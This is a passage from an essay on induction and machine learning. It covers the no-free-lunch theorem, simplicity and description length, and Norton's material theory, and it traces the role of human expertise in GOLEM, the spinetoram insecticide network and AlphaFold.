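If the program may assume that only fat solubility matters, there are four possible rules: everything kills, nothing kills, only fat-soluble compounds kill, or only the others do. Only one of these fits the five results, and the results for compounds 1 and 4 would have been enough to identify it. If the assumption is true, the program gets 3 out of 3. The weaker assumption that at most two of the three facts matter leaves two possible labellings of compounds 6, 7 and 8: "no, yes, yes" and "no, no, no". These agree that compound 6 is harmless but disagree about 7 and 8, so the best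 possible average is 2 out of 3. Testing compound 7 would settle both 7 and 8.

An assumption can also be false. When the chemist tested a heavy compound earlier, the aphids lived. If the same holds here, the program that considers only fat solubility gets 1 out of 3 right. More data could reveal a problem but could never lead the program to the right rule, because that rule is outside its hypothesis space.

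Wolpert applies this argument to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist trains each method on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who instead keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible rules, the second scientist does just as well. Nobody would work this way, and Wolpert concludes that scientists' trust in cross-validation amounts to an assumption about the world, one that is very hard to express mathematically.

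### Should every possible world count equally?

The obvious objection is that the averaging gives the eight labellings equal weight, which assumes that compound 7 has a 50% chance of killing aphids whatever the first five results were. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that all programs are equally good in such a universe.

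Williamson's equivocation norm can lead to the same result. Someone who treats the 256 labellings as the basic possibilities, and spreads belief evenly over those that fit the results, will never learn anything about an untested compound. Wolpert once called this a "maximum-entropy universe". Williamson's calibration norm avoids this problem by tying belief about the next case to the frequency among earlier ones. This works only if the next case comes from the same population, which is also an assumption.

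Wolpert replies that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in it. How well a program does depends on how closely it matches the problems people give it. Knowing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which program will do best. A second theorem averages over all possible distributions of problems, and again no program is best overall. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only raises the same question again, since Wolpert now has to explain why all distributions should count equally. They also doubt that it means anything to assign a probability to an entire learning situation.

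They also offer a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any program that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another program does well. For instance, the contrary program beats the solubility rule if the truth is "yes, no, no". Putnam's proof establishes a similar claim. The weaker claim survives the objection and is enough to show that every such program needs an inductive bias, but it doesn't show that each problem needs its own. If one assumption held across nearly all the problems people care about, somebody could build it into a program once and never consult a specialist again.

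### Simplicity as a general assumption

The leading candidate for such an assumption is that the world is simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue for it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average over all possible worlds is therefore mostly an average over worlds that look like coin tosses, and real data look quite different.

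They support this with experiments. When they used trained neural networks to compress the answers in real datasets, the answers took up far less space than random ones would. They also took tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised to new rows, even though the tables have no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and language models with random weights also leaned towards simple sequences. Finally, choosing among many learning methods by cross-validation caused little overfitting, so a program can make a choice that people used to make by inspecting the data.

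If the argument is right, the expert has very little left to supply at this step. The argument's weak point is the word "simple", because the length of a description depends on the language used. In the aphid table, the solubility rule mentions one property and the solubility-and-weight rule mentions two, so a preference for simplicity favours the solubility rule. But suppose another chemist records whether each compound is mixed, is heavy and contains chlorine, where "mixed" means fat-soluble or heavy but not both. These three facts carry the same information as the original ones. The solubility-and-weight rule becomes "mixed and not heavy", and the solubility rule becomes "mixed or heavy but not both". The solubility rule is now the more complicated one, so the same preference favours the solubility-and-weight rule.

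"Mixed" sounds contrived, but someone who had grown up with the word could say the same of "fat-soluble", which would mean "mixed or heavy but not both". Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version. Given any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, each has the shortest description in some language, and no language is privileged. Defenders of simplicity reply that, by the invariance theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data, this amount stops mattering. But nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, and the chemist's five results are far too few.

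In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general learner based on simplicity. His method predicts by combining all the programs that could have produced the data, giving shorter ones more weight. It eventually learns every pattern that a computer can generate. By Putnam's argument, no computer can carry it out, and Sterkenburg shows that any version a computer can run loses the universality that made the method attractive. Neth concludes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that either the method depends on an arbitrary choice of language or nobody can use it.

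Thornton (2011), in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, tries to avoid these difficulties by adapting Popper's strategy of doing without induction. A program that only looks for efficient ways to describe the data it already has will make predictions as a side effect. Given five white swans of various sizes, some flying and some swimming, the most efficient description is a single pattern, "white swan of any size, flying or swimming", which also covers a medium-sized flying swan not in the data. But Thornton grants that the predictions succeed only if the world is uniform. They also depend on somebody choosing to record size, colour, behaviour and species.

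None of this refutes Goldblum's experiments. Networks do favour short descriptions of a certain kind, and a wide range of real data have them. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the simplicity credited to modern networks as "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good", rather than a general principle of method. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), a learner of this type keeps a simple rule until there are enough data to justify a more complicated one, which neither guarantees nor prevents good generalisation. This is a drawback when data are scarce and the truth is complicated, as in much of biology, and there someone with the right assumption can still be a great help.

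### Learning the assumptions from other data

Perhaps a program could get this help from other data. In pre-training, engineers train a network on a large and varied dataset and then adapt it to a particular task, often with few examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* explains the benefit in terms of description length. The network has already learned structure from the first dataset, so a rule that would have needed a long description from scratch now needs only a short one, and the network can learn it from fewer examples.

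Suppose a program has complete results for twenty other insect species, and in all twenty at most two of the three facts mattered. It could adopt "at most two facts matter" as its assumption for aphids, and its best average would rise from 1.5 to 2 without anyone telling it anything about insects.

This works only if aphids are like the other twenty species. Wolpert considers a similar scheme, in which researchers record how various methods did on past problems and train a program to choose between them. The theorem applies to that program as well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a recent defence of Solomonoff's approach, likewise concedes that a learner needs a bias about its biases, which "itself cannot be learned via experience nor evolution".

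But the same regress applies to people, who can't justify their starting assumptions without going in a circle either. An entomologist learned about the waxy layer of insects from observation and textbooks, using a brain that came with biases. In the online notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that blank slates don't learn, and names natural selection as the obvious source of the restrictions that animals start with. Muhlstein describes evolution, culture and science as a single learning system that passes on its beliefs and includes the engineers who design networks. So the argument from Hume to Wolpert shows that something has to supply the assumptions, but it can't show that this has to be a human expert, because evolution supplied them to animals without any expertise.

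The remaining practical question is who or what has assumptions that suit the problem. Experts often do, and a pre-trained network may have learned many of the same ones, mostly from text that people wrote.

### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks the search for one general assumption was a mistake from the start. His alternative, the material theory of induction, is that the facts of each field justify its inferences. *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the example of Marie Curie, who examined a few specks of radium chloride and inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride. Nineteenth-century work on crystals justified the inference because it had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Curie could not have inferred that all samples were the size of those specks, although the two inferences have the same logical structure. Likewise, a long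 run of snowy winters supports a forecast of snow next winter if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming.

Norton also discusses the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The numbers alone do not determine the next one. If they are the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, the next number is 9. If they are 1 followed by the odd prime numbers, it is 11.

On this view, appeals to simplicity are shorthand for facts like these. A chemist prefers "fat-soluble" to "mixed" because fat solubility affects whether a molecule gets through an insect's outer layer. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) applies Norton's account to curve fitting, where a preference for simple curves is reliable only if the family of curves matches the facts of the domain. Any proof that simplicity works would then be circular, because it would have to assume that simplicity suits the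 domain.

Norton's critics say that the facts need support as well, because people established the rule about crystals by induction, which relied on further facts, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it far from clear that Norton escapes this regress. They do accept the local picture, and borrow a diagnosis from the philosopher Elliott Sober. He holds that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume wrongly concluded that they all need the same one. This is like concluding from "everyone has a mother" that someone is everyone's mother. Scientists also argue about local assumptions, such as whether the samples were pure, rather than about whether nature is uniform.

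Many standard learning methods are compatible with Norton's rejection of universal rules because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, they already have a place for local assumptions. Such a method takes two inputs, the data and a model, meaning the set of rules to consider. Mathematicians can then prove that the method does well relative to whatever model it receives. This is why cross-validation is better than its opposite, which picks the rule that does worst on held-out data, and the proof holds whether the data concern aphids or house prices.

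This fits the aphid program well. The procedure for finding the best cut-off was completely general, but the decision to look for cut-offs on fat solubility depended on domain knowledge. On this view, learning requires domain knowledge but does not require an expert. The fact about the waxy layer justifies the same inference whether it comes from a chemist, a database or a neural network trained on the literature.

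### Scientific and engineering expertise

Philosophers of science also disagree about whether machine learning is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on theories about the subject under study. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) starts from two opposing views. Hansen and Quinon hold that a machine learning project needs expert knowledge at every stage. Napoletani and colleagues hold that prior understanding of the phenomenon plays no role in how the methods build a model. In Pietsch's middle position, people need theory to frame a question and choose relevant variables, but the method then assumes nothing about how those variables depend on each other. Termine and colleagues object that Hansen and Quinon don't separate scientific knowledge from engineering skill, and propose to treat building a model and using it as separate questions.

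They illustrate what theory does in traditional modelling with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Its equations contain no route from infected back to susceptible. The modellers left it out because they knew from immunology that people who recover are immune, so they did not need to find this in the data.

No step in building a machine learning model requires anything similar. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors, and it works the same way whether the model predicts cancer risk or income. Engineers choose the type of network according to the format of the data, so they use the same type for moles and melanomas as for cats and dogs, and the same type for brain signals as for energy prices. Researchers studying psychiatric disorders used to select measurements such as the thickness of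 the cortex because neuroscience had linked them to particular disorders. Newer networks derive their own measurements from the raw brain scan. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent", meaning that engineers can use theory in them, as the designers of the protein-structure program AlphaFold did, but don't have to.

A network built without theory still needs assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but those assumptions apply to more than a single science. The networks that engineers use for images detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat every part of the picture alike. This design relies on substantive assumptions about images, which hold equally well for photographs of cats and of moles. Knowing when to make such assumptions is an engineering skill, and part of it can already be automated, because programs can search through network designs and keep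 those that do best on data held back from training.

Theory also enters a learning program through its data. Biologists who curate a database sort its entries under the terms they use in research, so a model trained on the database reflects their ideas, even if its engineers know no biology. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection". The influence can be substantial. For example, a network that learns to recognise cancer-causing mutations needs examples that somebody has already identified as cancer-causing. Its engineers could do without theory because biologists had identified those mutations earlier.

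Termine and colleagues argue that scientists need theory again when they want to use a model for more than prediction. Their example is a 2011 program by Capriotti and Altman that used 51 numbers per mutation to separate cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones. Because the program's output meant little to biologists, Capriotti and Altman compared its results with the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. They found that the cancer-causing mutations were strongly associated with terms such as "growth" and "kinase activity". Experiments had already tied those processes to cancer, so biologists could relate the model to what they knew and use it to explore further.

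This is a good argument that using a model in science takes domain knowledge, but a weaker one that it takes a domain expert. The comparison with the Gene Ontology was a calculation, made possible because biologists had already written their theory down in a form that a computer could read. A person still judged whether the match made sense, but nothing in the argument implies that only a person could. The example is also fairly easy, because the model agreed with established biology. If the highest-scoring process had been one that nobody had connected with cancer, someone would have had to design an experiment to find out whether the model had made a discovery or a mistake, because the Gene Ontology could not have settled the question.

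Researchers including Pearl also argue that models with built-in domain theory will predict better in cases unlike their training data. The success of general-purpose models suggests otherwise. It fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorem can't settle this disagreement, because general-purpose models make assumptions too. Settling it requires comparing systems built with different amounts of domain knowledge.

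## What people put into successful learning programs: proteins and an insecticide

Since the early 1990s, researchers have trained many programs to predict how proteins fold, and these programs can be compared because researchers wrote very different amounts of chemistry into them. GOLEM, which Gillies used to argue for inductivism, was an early one, and AlphaFold is the best known. The insecticide spinetoram, which Williamson counted among machine learning's successes, is an example of the same division of labour between people and programs in a commercial laboratory.

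### How GOLEM learned rules about proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, and parts of it often coil into a spiral called an alpha-helix. In 1992 the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, the biologist Michael Sternberg and Ross King used GOLEM to learn which residues lie in a helix.

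GOLEM is an inductive logic programming system. The user writes examples and background knowledge as logical statements, and the program looks for rules in the same language that explain the examples. Imperial College London's *Predicting protein secondary structure* describes the original files, in which the positive examples are positions in a helix and the negative examples are positions outside one. Some background facts state which residue occupies which position, and others mark out runs of nine neighbouring positions. The rest cover chemistry, such as whether each amino acid is hydrophobic (repels water), how large and how polar it is, whether it carries a charge, and whether it is aromatic (contains a certain kind of ring). The files also state that one level of polarity is lower than the next.

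GOLEM generalises from a pair of examples by keeping what they have in common. Here is a simplified case with two invented helix positions.

| | Residue at the position | Next residue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | leucine: hydrophobic, large | glutamate: polar, charged |
| Example 2 | valine: hydrophobic, small | serine: polar, uncharged |
| In common | hydrophobic | polar |

The resulting rule is that a position lies in a helix if its residue is hydrophobic and the next one is polar. GOLEM then checks the rule against the negative examples. If the rule covers too many of them, GOLEM discards it and tries another pair. Otherwise it adds a further helix position, which usually makes the rule more general, and continues as long as the rule gains helix positions without covering too many others. It then drops any conditions that make no difference, sets aside the examples the rule covers,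 and starts again on the rest.

Without the chemical facts, this procedure would treat leucine and valine as two different symbols with nothing in common, and the only rule covering both would be one that allows any residue. Popper said that the makers of an induction machine must decide which things count as similar, and GOLEM's makers did this by entering a table of chemical properties.

The training data came from 12 proteins with 1,612 residues in total. One rule GOLEM found puts a residue in a helix if the following conditions hold.

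| Place in the chain | Condition on the residue there |
| --- | --- |
| Four before | neither proline nor lysine |
| Three before | small or polar, and not aromatic |
| One before | not aromatic |
| The residue itself | very hydrophobic, and not aromatic |
| One after | large, and not aromatic |
| Two after | hydrophobic |
| Four after | large |

The rule also compares the residue two positions before with the one four positions after. A biochemist can make sense of parts of this, since proline, for example, rarely fits inside a helix. But nobody had specified which properties mattered at which positions, and GOLEM chose this combination from an enormous number of possible combinations.

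Rules like this one gave patchy predictions, with stray helix residues. Real helices are continuous, so the researchers added the predictions to the background knowledge and ran GOLEM again to learn how helix positions cluster. They then tested the rules on four proteins, with 416 residues, that were unrelated to the first 12. *Modelling the structure and function of enzymes by machine learning* (Sternberg, Lewis and colleagues, 1992) reports an accuracy of 81%. An earlier learning program had reached 73% on the same data, and a standard statistical method 72%. The best published result for this class of protein, from a neural network, was 76%.

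The improvement from 73% to 81% amounts to about 33 more correct residues. That is probably not just luck, but residues in the same protein are not independent, and four proteins are a small sample.

A more important limitation is that all 16 proteins belonged to the alpha/alpha class, whose folded shapes consist mostly of helices. Muggleton's review, *Scientific Knowledge Discovery Using Inductive Logic Programming*, calls this "a restricted sub-problem" and gives the published accuracy for proteins in general as 50% to 60%, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Anyone using GOLEM's rules on a new protein had to know already that it was in the alpha/alpha class.

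People therefore supplied the labelled structures, the chemical vocabulary, the window of nine residues and the class of protein, and GOLEM found which combinations of properties are associated with a helix. In a 1994 passage that Muggleton quotes, Sternberg similarly wrote that people first develop a way to represent the system, machine learning uses it to find new rules, and then "human intervention is required for interpretation of the rules" before the cycle repeats.

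### Drugs that block a bacterial enzyme

King, Muggleton, Sternberg and colleagues also tried GOLEM on drug design. Trimethoprim is an antibiotic that blocks dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make DNA. It blocks the human version much less. Chemists had made many variants by attaching different chemical groups to the same core, and had measured how strongly each blocked the bacterial enzyme.

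Imperial College London's *Discovering rules for the inhibition of E. Coli Dihydrofolate Reductase* explains how the researchers turned this into logic. All the compounds share a template with three places where a group can go, so one short statement describes each drug. The statement for drug 55 lists a chlorine atom, an amine group and a methyl group. Other statements give each group's scores on nine chemical properties, such as a polarity of 3 for bromine.

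Each example was a statement that one drug blocks the enzyme more strongly than another. This suited GOLEM, which learns from true or false statements rather than measurements on a scale. Pairing the drugs also produced more examples from a small dataset, since the 44 training compounds can form up to 946 pairs.

On 11 compounds held back for testing, GOLEM's rules were more accurate than a standard regression equation, which predicts a drug's activity by adding up contributions from a few properties. Muggleton calls the advantage slight and puts more weight on the content of the rules, which described good inhibitors by their polarity, flexibility and ability to form hydrogen bonds. Sternberg and colleagues report that the rules broadly agreed with the shape of the enzyme's binding site, which crystallographers had already worked out.

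The agreement is good evidence that the rules captured something real, because GOLEM had information only about the drugs, not the enzyme. But it also means that specialists in this enzyme learned little from the rules. Logic wasn't essential here, because a person can describe each of these simple compounds by a fixed row of numbers, and ordinary statistical methods then predict about as well. Logic became useful for a related family, the triazines, where the attached groups can carry rings with further groups attached, and a fixed set of columns no longer works well.

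GOLEM's successor, Progol, has a better claim to a discovery. Researchers used it to predict which compounds cause genetic mutations. On 188 compounds it only matched an earlier regression study, but the regression researchers had set aside another 44 as unpredictable by their method. Progol was right on 85.7% of these, against 66.7% for regression. It used a single rule, which specialists judged to be a new warning sign in a molecule's structure.

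### Spinetoram

The spinosyns are natural insecticides made by a soil bacterium. Each is a large ring-shaped molecule with two sugars attached. Dow AgroSciences sold a mixture of two of them as spinosad, which kills caterpillars and some other pests of vegetables but is weak against several important pests of fruit trees. The company wanted a better version, but this was difficult because the molecules can be changed in many places and most changes made them less effective.

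Dow's researchers tried to predict from data how changing a molecule would affect its potency. They used quantitative structure–activity relationships, which are formulas fitted to predict potency from numbers that describe each molecule. After several early attempts failed, they tried an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a transformed total. Training adjusts the weights. A simple regression adds up a separate contribution for each feature of a molecule, but a network can also learn that a change in one place helps only if the rest of the molecule has a certain form.

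The network took a numerical description of a spinosyn and predicted how toxic it would be to larvae of the tobacco budworm, a moth whose caterpillars attack cotton and tobacco. It learned from spinosyns and variants that the company had already made and tested. The researchers could then use it to predict the toxicity of molecules that nobody had made.

The network's predictions pointed to one of the two sugars, a rhamnose with three methyl groups. *Natural products as insecticides* (Sparks, Crouse and Durst, 2001) reports that chemists made several compounds with changes to this sugar and found them markedly more active against caterpillars than spinosad. It also reports that ordinary regression explained much of the activity of the spinosyns and their close relatives from properties of the whole molecule, including its calculated fat solubility. The regression helps chemists compare existing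 compounds, but unlike the network, it doesn't show which part of the molecule to change, because many different changes can raise fat solubility.

Getting from there to a product took several more steps:

1. The chemists combined the network's suggestion with what they knew from other variants, and settled on replacing one methyl group on the sugar with a slightly larger ethyl group.
2. The bacterium normally puts a methyl group at that place, which leaves no room for the ethyl group. Galm and Sparks (2015), in *Natural product derived insecticides*, describe how a genetic block stopped the bacterium from doing this. The blocked strain makes two other spinosyns, J and L, in which that place is free.
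3. The chemists attached the ethyl group to both. In the compound made from J, they also added hydrogen across a double bond in the ring system.
4. The company developed a manufacturing process that recycles the catalysts and most of the solvents.

Spinetoram is the mixture of these two products. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it in 2007 and gave it an award for designing greener chemicals in 2008. The award citation, in the EPA's *Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge*, compares it with azinphos-methyl and phosmet, two older insecticides widely used on fruit and nut trees. Spinetoram is more than 1,000 times less toxic to mammals than azinphos-methyl when swallowed, and 44 times less toxic than phosmet. Growers also need 10 to 34 times less of it. The company expected it to replace about 1.8 million pounds of such insecticides in the United States in its first five years.

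The EPA's summary goes straight from the network's predictions to spinetoram as "the result", but the chemists' accounts give the network a smaller role. Its predictions pointed them to a promising region of the molecule, and they chose the compound themselves. Nobody can say how long they would have taken to reach that sugar without the network, because no second team worked without one. Still, Sparks and colleagues counted more than 800 synthetic variants by 2001. When most changes to a molecule make it worse, a suggestion that leads to several clear improvements is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

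The network also depended on the chemists for its data. It could learn about the rhamnose only because they had already made and tested variants of the molecule, and their choice of variants determined what it could learn.

### AlphaFold 2

GOLEM predicted only whether each residue lies in a helix. Predicting where every atom in a protein ends up is harder. Experimenters can determine these positions by methods such as X-ray crystallography, which is slow and expensive and doesn't work on every protein. According to Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 structures by 2020.

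DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive. In 2020 it entered the program in CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

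The program relied on much more than solved structures. For each protein, it first searches databases for related sequences from other species and lines them up. These alignments are useful because of an idea that biologists had worked on since the 1990s. The invented example below shows the electric charge on two residues that are far apart in the chain.

| Species | Residue 12 | Residue 57 |
| --- | --- | --- |
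| A | positive | negative |
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | positive |
| D | negative | positive |
| E | positive | negative |

The charges on the two residues vary between species but are always opposite. Opposite charges attract, so the residues probably touch in the folded protein. When a mutation reversed one charge, the protein would have held together only if the other reversed too. A long alignment of related sequences contains many such hints about which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences.

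DeepMind's researchers also built geometry into the network. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues and updates the entries in triangles, because if residue A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. The last part of the network treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and it gives the same answer however the whole protein is rotated. The bond lengths and angles come from chemists' standard values, and a penalty in training discourages atoms from overlapping.

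The researchers tested how much these features mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the network. Removing the special handling of rigid pieces hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy fell much more when they also removed the step in which the network repeatedly refines its own answer. The built-in geometry was therefore partly a backup, since the rest of the network could often make up for its absence.

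Zakharova stresses that people can access little of what AlphaFold learned. It has predicted over 200 million structures, but biologists have not extracted any general principle of protein folding from it. AlphaFold does vastly better than GOLEM, whose rules covered a tiny part of the problem, but GOLEM's rules, unlike what AlphaFold learned, were in a form that a biochemist could read and criticise.

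Zakharova sees a conflict between three individually plausible claims: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge, and that scientific knowledge must be accessible to at least one human. Zakharova rejects the last claim, arguing that researchers already rely on AlphaFold's predictions without checking each one, and that knowledge belongs to science as a collective enterprise rather than to individuals.

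Zakharova discusses the objection that knowing a method's success rate isn't the same as knowing that a particular answer is right, just as someone who knows the odds of a lottery doesn't know that their ticket will lose. The comparison doesn't quite fit AlphaFold, which also gives a confidence estimate for each part of each structure, so a user knows more than its overall success rate. But if these estimates justify trust, they do so because people compared them with experiments. The experimental archive therefore supports even the predictions that nobody tests.

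### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs removed much of the machinery based on rigid pieces and standard bond angles, which suit a chain of amino acids but not the enormous variety of other molecules. AlphaFold 3 starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into place, much as image generators turn random pixels into a picture. The design of this part of the network doesn't guarantee the same answer for a rotated protein, so the researchers rotated the training examples at random to teach it that orientation doesn't matter. They also cut back the part that processes alignments and dropped the penalties for chemically impossible shapes.

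Accuracy didn't fall overall. On a standard test with drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of them correctly, compared with about 52% for a widely used physics-based program that was given the protein's solved structure.

The simpler design had drawbacks, however. Some molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form in 4.4% of cases on the same test. It sometimes placed atoms on top of each other. It also tended to predict compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To correct the last problem, the researchers added training data predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2, which represents these parts as long, loose loops.

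AlphaFold 3's developers kept some of the domain knowledge. The model still uses alignments, updates its table of pairs in triangles, and receives a reference shape for each small molecule.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that hand-built knowledge helps a program for a while, but that progress then stalls and a more general method overtakes it. His examples include chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs built on human strategy, as well as speech recognition and computer vision.

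Comparing GOLEM with AlphaFold supports this. GOLEM's makers had to record which amino acids repel water and which are large, whereas AlphaFold receives the 20 amino acids as bare symbols and learns the properties it needs from data. The change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 also supports this, because the researchers removed hand-built geometry and the program became more widely useful.

The first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 with a type of network developed for images. AlphaFold 2 replaced it with a network designed around proteins, and this brought the largest improvement in the program's history. Computing power can't have been the main reason, since AlphaFold 2 trained for about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which was modest for a leading AI system even then.

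Sutton could reasonably reply that the lesson is about the long run and that 2020 was too early to judge. But that reply makes the lesson difficult to test, because any success for built-in knowledge can count as temporary. The protein programs better fit a narrower claim, that built-in knowledge is most valuable when data are scarce, because it saves a program from learning the same thing from examples. The narrower claim also agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem, by which a program's assumptions must come from some source.

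Looking at what the data contained makes the general method's victory less clear.

| Program | Knowledge that people wrote into the program | Knowledge already in the data | What the program found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOLEM, proteins | chemical properties, a window of nine residues | 12 solved structures from one class | readable rules for helices |
| GOLEM, drugs | a shared template, nine properties of each group | measured strength of 44 drugs | rules that matched the enzyme's known shape |
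| Spinosyn network | a numerical description of each molecule | potency of variants that chemists chose to make | a region of the molecule worth changing |
| AlphaFold 2 | triangles, rigid pieces, bond lengths | the Protein Data Bank, related sequences | accurate shapes for single proteins |
| AlphaFold 3 | triangles, reference shapes | the same, plus predictions from AlphaFold 2 | shapes of proteins together with other molecules |

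GOLEM's makers supplied its chemistry partly as written facts. AlphaFold got its chemistry almost entirely from its data, an archive that contains much more expertise than a list of measurements would. Crystallographers use X-rays to produce a blurred map, then fit a chain of atoms into it using known bond lengths and angles. The structures in the archive therefore obey the rules of chemistry. AlphaFold 3 could do without a penalty for impossible shapes partly because its training examples contained so few of them.

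Human expertise now enters through the archived data a program learns from, and more human work lies behind each prediction. GOLEM used 12 solved structures, while AlphaFold used the accumulated work of thousands of laboratories over half a century. Nobody had to do that work specifically for AlphaFold, and it doesn't have to be repeated for the next protein. Once a program has learned from an archive, it can make 200 million predictions without the expert who would otherwise be needed at the keyboard for each new problem.

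### Since AlphaFold 3

In 2025 researchers at Apple released SimpleFold, which goes further in Sutton's direction. It uses no triangles or alignments and is built from the same general-purpose parts as a language model. With three billion adjustable numbers, it comes close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But the researchers trained it on about nine million structures, nearly all of them predictions by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2. They also gave it the output of a language model trained on protein sequences from many species, which had probably absorbed much of what an alignment contains. SimpleFold shows that a network can represent how proteins fold without built-in geometry, but it leaves open whether such a network could have learned this from the experimental archive alone.

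In another 2025 study, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether these programs had learned chemistry or had learned to recognise familiar cases. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered its sequence so that the binding pocket lost the side chains that hold ATP in place. In another version, they filled the pocket with bulky residues. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs mostly kept placing ATP in the same position, even where it no longer fitted, a mistake that a chemist who understood why ATP binds there would not have made.

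A benchmark called Runs N' Poses, also from 2025, supports the same conclusion. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected about 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after the programs' training cutoff. The programs did well on structures that resembled their training data and much worse on the rest. This matters for drug discovery because the most valuable targets are often unfamiliar.

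Better training might also fix these failures, so they don't yet show that programs need built-in chemistry. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its new drug-design system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses. The company published the results but not the system's design, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from more data, more computing or more chemistry.

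Predicting how strongly a drug binds, which was GOLEM's task with trimethoprim, has lagged behind predicting shapes because no archive of binding measurements is as good as the archive of shapes. Laboratories have published millions of such measurements, but they measured different things under different conditions. In 2025, researchers at MIT and their partners built Boltz-2, a program that approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulation on some tests and runs about a thousand times faster. Much of their work went into deciding which measurements to trust and which could be compared.

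## Forming hypotheses

The programs for proteins and drugs worked on questions that people had already framed. GOLEM's makers knew they wanted a rule about residues, and Boltz-2 can only predict how molecules fit and bind. Philosophers who deny that machines can form hypotheses usually mean more ambitious ones, such as the idea that matter consists of atoms. They think no procedure leads from observations to ideas like that.

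Popper held this view, and Miller quotes an earlier statement of it by William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, who wrote in 1847 that discovery depends on "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". Carl Hempel argued for the view in the textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) because theories often use terms that appear nowhere in the data they explain. Chemists weighed and heated substances for centuries, but the term "atom" did not appear in their measurements. To get from those measurements to atomic theory, a rule would have had to introduce a new term. Hempel concluded that there are no "generally applicable 'rules of induction'" and that scientists need imagination to get from data to theory.

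Hempel did allow for simple cases. If someone has measured the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a mechanical routine can fit a curve to the results. But someone must first have guessed that the length depends on the temperature and on nothing else that varied.

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap, the leading advocate of a logic of induction, agreed that nobody could build a machine that takes in a report of observations and gives out a suitable hypothesis. Corfield (2009), in *Automated conjecture formation*, sets Carnap's passage beside Popper's remark that induction is a myth.

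Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered Popper in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) by distinguishing between finding a pattern in the data and claiming that the pattern will continue. For example, the string ABMCDMEFMGHM follows the alphabet in pairs, with an M after each pair. A program can find this rule by trying one pattern after another, and the rule correctly describes those twelve letters whatever the thirteenth is. Hume's problem arises only when someone uses the rule to predict the thirteenth letter.

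Simon saw discovery as a search through possible hypotheses. Some ways of searching are more efficient than others, and an account of the efficient ones would be a logic of discovery. Patrick Langley, who worked with Simon, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that people used to have to search the space of laws and models themselves. Langley saw no reason not to hand some of that work to machines, as astronomers did with focusing their telescopes.

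### Searching for equations

Langley, Simon and their colleagues wrote a series of programs to test this idea, and named them BACON after Francis Bacon. An early version takes a table of numbers and applies three rules:

- If a column has the same value in every row, report it as a law.
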